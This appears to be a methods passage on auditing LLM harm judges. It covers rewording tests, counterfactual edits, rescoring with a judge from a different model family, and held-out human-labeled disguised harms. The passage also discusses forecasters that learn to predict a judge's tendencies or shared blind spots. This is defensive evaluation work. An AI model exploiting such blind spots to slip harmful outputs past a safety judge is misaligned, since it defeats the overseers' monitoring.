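An evaluator can reword outputs in ways that shouldn't affect their harmfulness and check whether the judge's verdict changes. Xu and colleagues used several such changes, including rephrasing a text in another style, adding empty sentences and making every claim more hesitant or more extreme. People should check a sample to confirm that rewording preserved the harmful property or its absence. If two equally harmful versions get different verdicts, one verdict must be wrong, so the evaluator can detect an error without knowing which verdict is right. If 1% of pairs get different verdicts, the judge's average error rate over the two versions is at least 0.5%, or 50 times a harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

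The evaluator should also make changes that ought to alter the verdict, such as deleting the steps that make a recipe work. A judge that still flags the result is probably responding to the topic or tone.

In the tests by Xu and colleagues, a score passes if it doesn't rise by a statistically significant amount after a manipulation. For rare harms this standard is too easy to meet with a small sample. Even if no verdict changes in 300 pairs, the true share of changes could be as high as 1%, so the evaluator should report that upper limit along with the result.

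An evaluator can also rescore the same forecasts with a judge from a different model family. The two judges will probably flag outputs at different rates, so the evaluator should first use separate outputs to adjust the overall level of each forecaster's forecasts to the new judge. If a forecaster's lead then disappears, it probably came from predicting the first judge's tendencies. If the lead remains, the forecaster may still have learned to predict mistakes that both judges make.

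To find those mistakes, the developer needs cases labeled by people and must keep them out of the training data for the judge, the forecaster and any weighting model. Some should be harms that people discovered without a judge's help, for example through incident reports or by asking specialists to write disguised versions of known harms. If a judge flags none of 30 examples of one kind of harm, its sensitivity to that kind is below about 10%, at 95% confidence. The developer can't use these examples to estimate how common the harm is or, as with a red team's saved successes, to rank forecasters.
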